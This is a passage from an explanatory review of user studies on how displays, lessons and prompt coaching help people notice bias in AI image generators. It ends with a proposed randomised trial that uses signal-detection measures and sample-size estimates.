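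This would be useful if true, but the evidence is weak. The sample included only 85 Republicans, split between the two formats. The difference among them has a p-value of 0.0004, which is well below the 1% threshold, but keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across 114 tests requires a threshold of about 0.0004, so the result is borderline. It would need confirmation in a study designed to test it.

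### Why agreement between answers can mislead

Displays of several outputs can also give users false confidence. Swoopes and colleagues compared showing one GPT-4 answer with showing ten and found no significant effects. They had only 19 participants, so a comparison of two conditions would reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. Their interviews are more useful because they show how people interpreted the sets of answers.

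Some participants treated agreement among the outputs as a sign of reliability. One group asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and GPT-4 gave the same main answer each time. One member inferred that GPT-4 was drawing on a reliable source, and another would no longer bother to check the answer on Google. A participant with a different question trusted the system more when it gave several answers, because they could always find one they approved of.

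Agreement is good evidence when the sources make their mistakes independently. If ten people who have never met give the same account of an accident, they are probably right. But ten answers from one model all come from the same training, so they can all repeat the same mistake. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, that answer will be the majority in 97% of ten-answer sets.

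The same point applies to numerical answers. If a user averages n independently sampled answers, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance / n

Here bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the truth, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. Suppose the truth is 100 and the model's answers average 120 with a standard deviation of 10. The typical error is about 22 for one answer and 20 for the average of ten. Averaging more answers would reduce the scatter but not the bias, so the typical error would never fall below 20.

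When an image model is consistently biased, its outputs agree with each other because of the bias. If a model draws men in 99% of its pictures of doctors, a display of ten pictures will show only men about 90% of the time. The display is meant to make users suspicious, but a user who takes agreement as a sign of reliability could conclude that the model is right about doctors.

Disagreement among outputs is more informative for factual questions, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. But for an open prompt such as "a doctor", users often want variety. The display's caption could read, for example, "These pictures show what this model tends to draw, not what doctors look like".

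### Teaching people about stereotypes

Some tools try to help users without showing them a distribution. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a one-page lesson and automatic feedback with 103 US adults, 35 of whom had a disability, in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*. Participants imagined preparing a presentation about people with disabilities. They rated ten pictures from DALL-E 3 on how well each represented the person and how likely they would be to use it.

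Two of the ten pictures had no stereotypes. The others came in pairs from four categories:

- pictures that invite pity
- pictures that make the person look superhuman or otherwise extreme
- pictures centred on medical care or death
- pictures that get assistive devices wrong, for example by giving a blind person a blindfold

Participants then read a short notice that AI can make mistakes and rated the pictures again, with their earlier answers visible. Before this second round, about half read the lesson, which explained the four categories with examples. Separately, about half saw feedback from GPT-4o-mini under each picture, so some participants had both kinds of help and some had neither.

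After reading the lesson, people said they were less likely to use the stereotyped pictures. Their average rating fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, a significantly different change from that of people who hadn't read it. Their ratings of the pictures without stereotypes didn't change significantly, so the lesson doesn't seem to have made them reject pictures in general. The lesson had no significant effect on how well they thought the stereotyped pictures represented people, although the result was close to significance (p = 0.06).

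The lesson also reduced people's confidence in their own judgement. Mack and colleagues suggest that participants had been more confident before they understood how complex the subject was. If so, the drop may be healthy. But the finding needs confirmation, because the statistical model behind it has a standard error of zero for one of its terms, which often indicates a problem in fitting the model.

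Neither kind of help significantly changed trust in image generators. Many participants criticised particular pictures but still trusted the tools in general, because they expected the quality to vary.

### Why the automatic feedback didn't help

The feedback had no significant effect on either rating, and its mistakes may be one reason. The study used a pool of 50 pictures, 40 with stereotypes and ten without. GPT-4o-mini found no stereotype in 17 of the 40 stereotyped pictures and wrongly reported a stereotype in two of the other ten. Mack and colleagues express these errors as 34% and 4% of all 50 pictures, but they amount to 43% of the stereotyped pictures and 20% of the others.

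When the feedback was wrong, participants still changed their ratings in line with it slightly more than half the time. Some would probably have changed their ratings in the same direction anyway, so a comparison with people who saw no feedback would show its influence more clearly. One participant acknowledged that AI can make mistakes but still raised the rating of a stereotyped picture because the feedback reported no stereotypes.

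Other participants recognised a stereotype but still wanted to use the picture. Many wanted the person to "look disabled", and one decided based on a wheelchair alone. Others changed their minds completely, including two who lowered their rating of a picture of a blindfolded person from 7 to 1. So people who noticed a stereotype acted differently depending on what they thought the picture was for.

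Correcting a bias after noticing it can also be difficult. In a second study, ten people used a working version with both kinds of help and made 119 pictures. Some recognised a stereotype but couldn't write a prompt that removed it. One woman knew from a blind client that some blind people put a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. She asked for a picture of this, but after five pictures failed to show it, she began to wonder whether people really did it.

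Mack and colleagues limited the lesson to stereotypes visible in a single picture and deliberately left out those that appear only across a set, such as too many wheelchairs. A respectful picture of a wheelchair user would pass their test, even if the model almost never drew a disabled person without a wheelchair. A display of many outputs could reveal that pattern but wouldn't explain why a blindfold is insulting, so the lesson and the display could work well together.

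### Coaching people as they write prompts

In *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that checks a user's prompt before any picture appears, warns of possible bias and suggests more inclusive wording. According to Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026), if a user asked for beautiful girls in a forest, the tool would warn that the prompt defines female beauty by appearance and suggest "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

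The researchers randomly assigned 344 people to inclusive coaching, to coaching that only encouraged more detailed prompts, or to no coaching. Each participant made a picture of any character and answered a questionnaire. People who received the inclusive coaching reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than people without coaching. They also felt more able to write effective prompts than either of the other groups did.

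However, both kinds of coaching frustrated users more than no coaching did. Some people felt that the tool was scolding them, and it issued a warning even for the prompt "a cute toad". Others complained that it criticised their prompts and then produced biased pictures anyway. The researchers suggest tailoring the warnings to the prompt and letting users switch the coaching off.

These results show what people believed, not how well they could recognise bias. A tool that tells people AI is biased will probably make more of them agree with that statement in a questionnaire. Penn State also reports the gain in awareness only against no coaching, not against detailed coaching, so part of the gain could come from having to stop and think about the prompt.

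Like Varif.ai's sliders, changing the prompt can hide the model's bias. If a user replaces "girls" with "individuals", the picture no longer shows how the model draws girls.

Chen and colleagues report that the coaching indirectly increased trust by making people think more about their prompts, whereas trust fell in GLEaN's experiment. Either change could be good or bad, depending on whether the model is trustworthy. Chen and colleagues also found that the coaching indirectly increased people's sense that their trust was well judged, but that sense can be wrong. To measure directly whether trust is well judged, researchers would have to check whether people trust a model more on prompts where its outputs are balanced than on prompts where they are skewed.

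### A trial that could settle the question

The table shows how four of these studies measured each outcome.

| Study | Noticing | Size of the skew | Trust | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Ratings of five groups | Not measured | Questionnaire | Stated plans |
| Swoopes and colleagues | Interviews | Not measured | Questionnaire | Not measured |
| Mack and colleagues | Ratings of single pictures | Not measured | One question | Stated likelihood of use, and ten people rewriting prompts |
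| Chen and colleagues | Self-reported awareness | Not measured | Questionnaire | Self-reported confidence |

A better trial would randomly assign members of the public to five groups. One group would see no pictures and guess what the model draws. Another would use a mock image generator that returns one picture at a time, as in ordinary use. The third would see a grid of 50 pictures, the fourth the same grid with a bar chart and a margin of error, and the fifth an averaged portrait.

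The researchers would need to know the true share of women in each set. They could build the sets from hand-labelled pictures, so that women make up exactly 10%, 35%, 50% or 90% of a set. Some sets should match common stereotypes, some should contradict them and some should be balanced. Otherwise, people who assume that AI always favours men would score well without looking at the pictures.

The trial would measure the outcomes in this order:

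1. **Noticing.** Participants describe what stands out before anyone mentions bias. People who don't know which display each participant saw then check whether the answer mentions the skew. GLEaN's survey included a similar open question, but the paper's analysis covers only the ratings.
2. **Size.** Participants estimate how many of the next 100 pictures would show women. The score is the distance between the estimate and the true figure.
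3. **Trust.** Participants say how far they would rely on the model for each prompt. A good display should lower trust for the skewed prompts more than for the balanced ones.
4. **Action.** Participants make a leaflet with the image generator. The researchers record whether they reword prompts, generate more pictures or choose a different mix of people.

Counting correct detections isn't enough for the first outcome, because a display could simply make people suspicious of everything. A measure from signal detection theory, written d′, takes false alarms into account:

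d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of skewed sets in which people report a skew, and the false alarm rate is the share of balanced sets in which they do. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, and the score is z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm rate). Suppose one display leads to 80% hits and 60% false alarms, and another to 70% hits and 20% false alarms. Their scores are 0.59 and 1.37, so the second display is much better even though it produces fewer hits.

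The trial would need about 175 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations 80% of the time with a 5% threshold, or 260 with a 1% threshold. Showing that two displays differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations would take about 190 per group. Five groups would therefore need roughly 900 to 1,300 people, which is practical for an online study. The researchers should publish their main comparison and threshold beforehand, and recruit enough people from the demographic groups in the pictures to see whether they notice different things.

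A week later, participants should predict the mix for new prompts and make another leaflet without any display. Anyone who then does better than the ordinary-use group has learned something lasting about the model.
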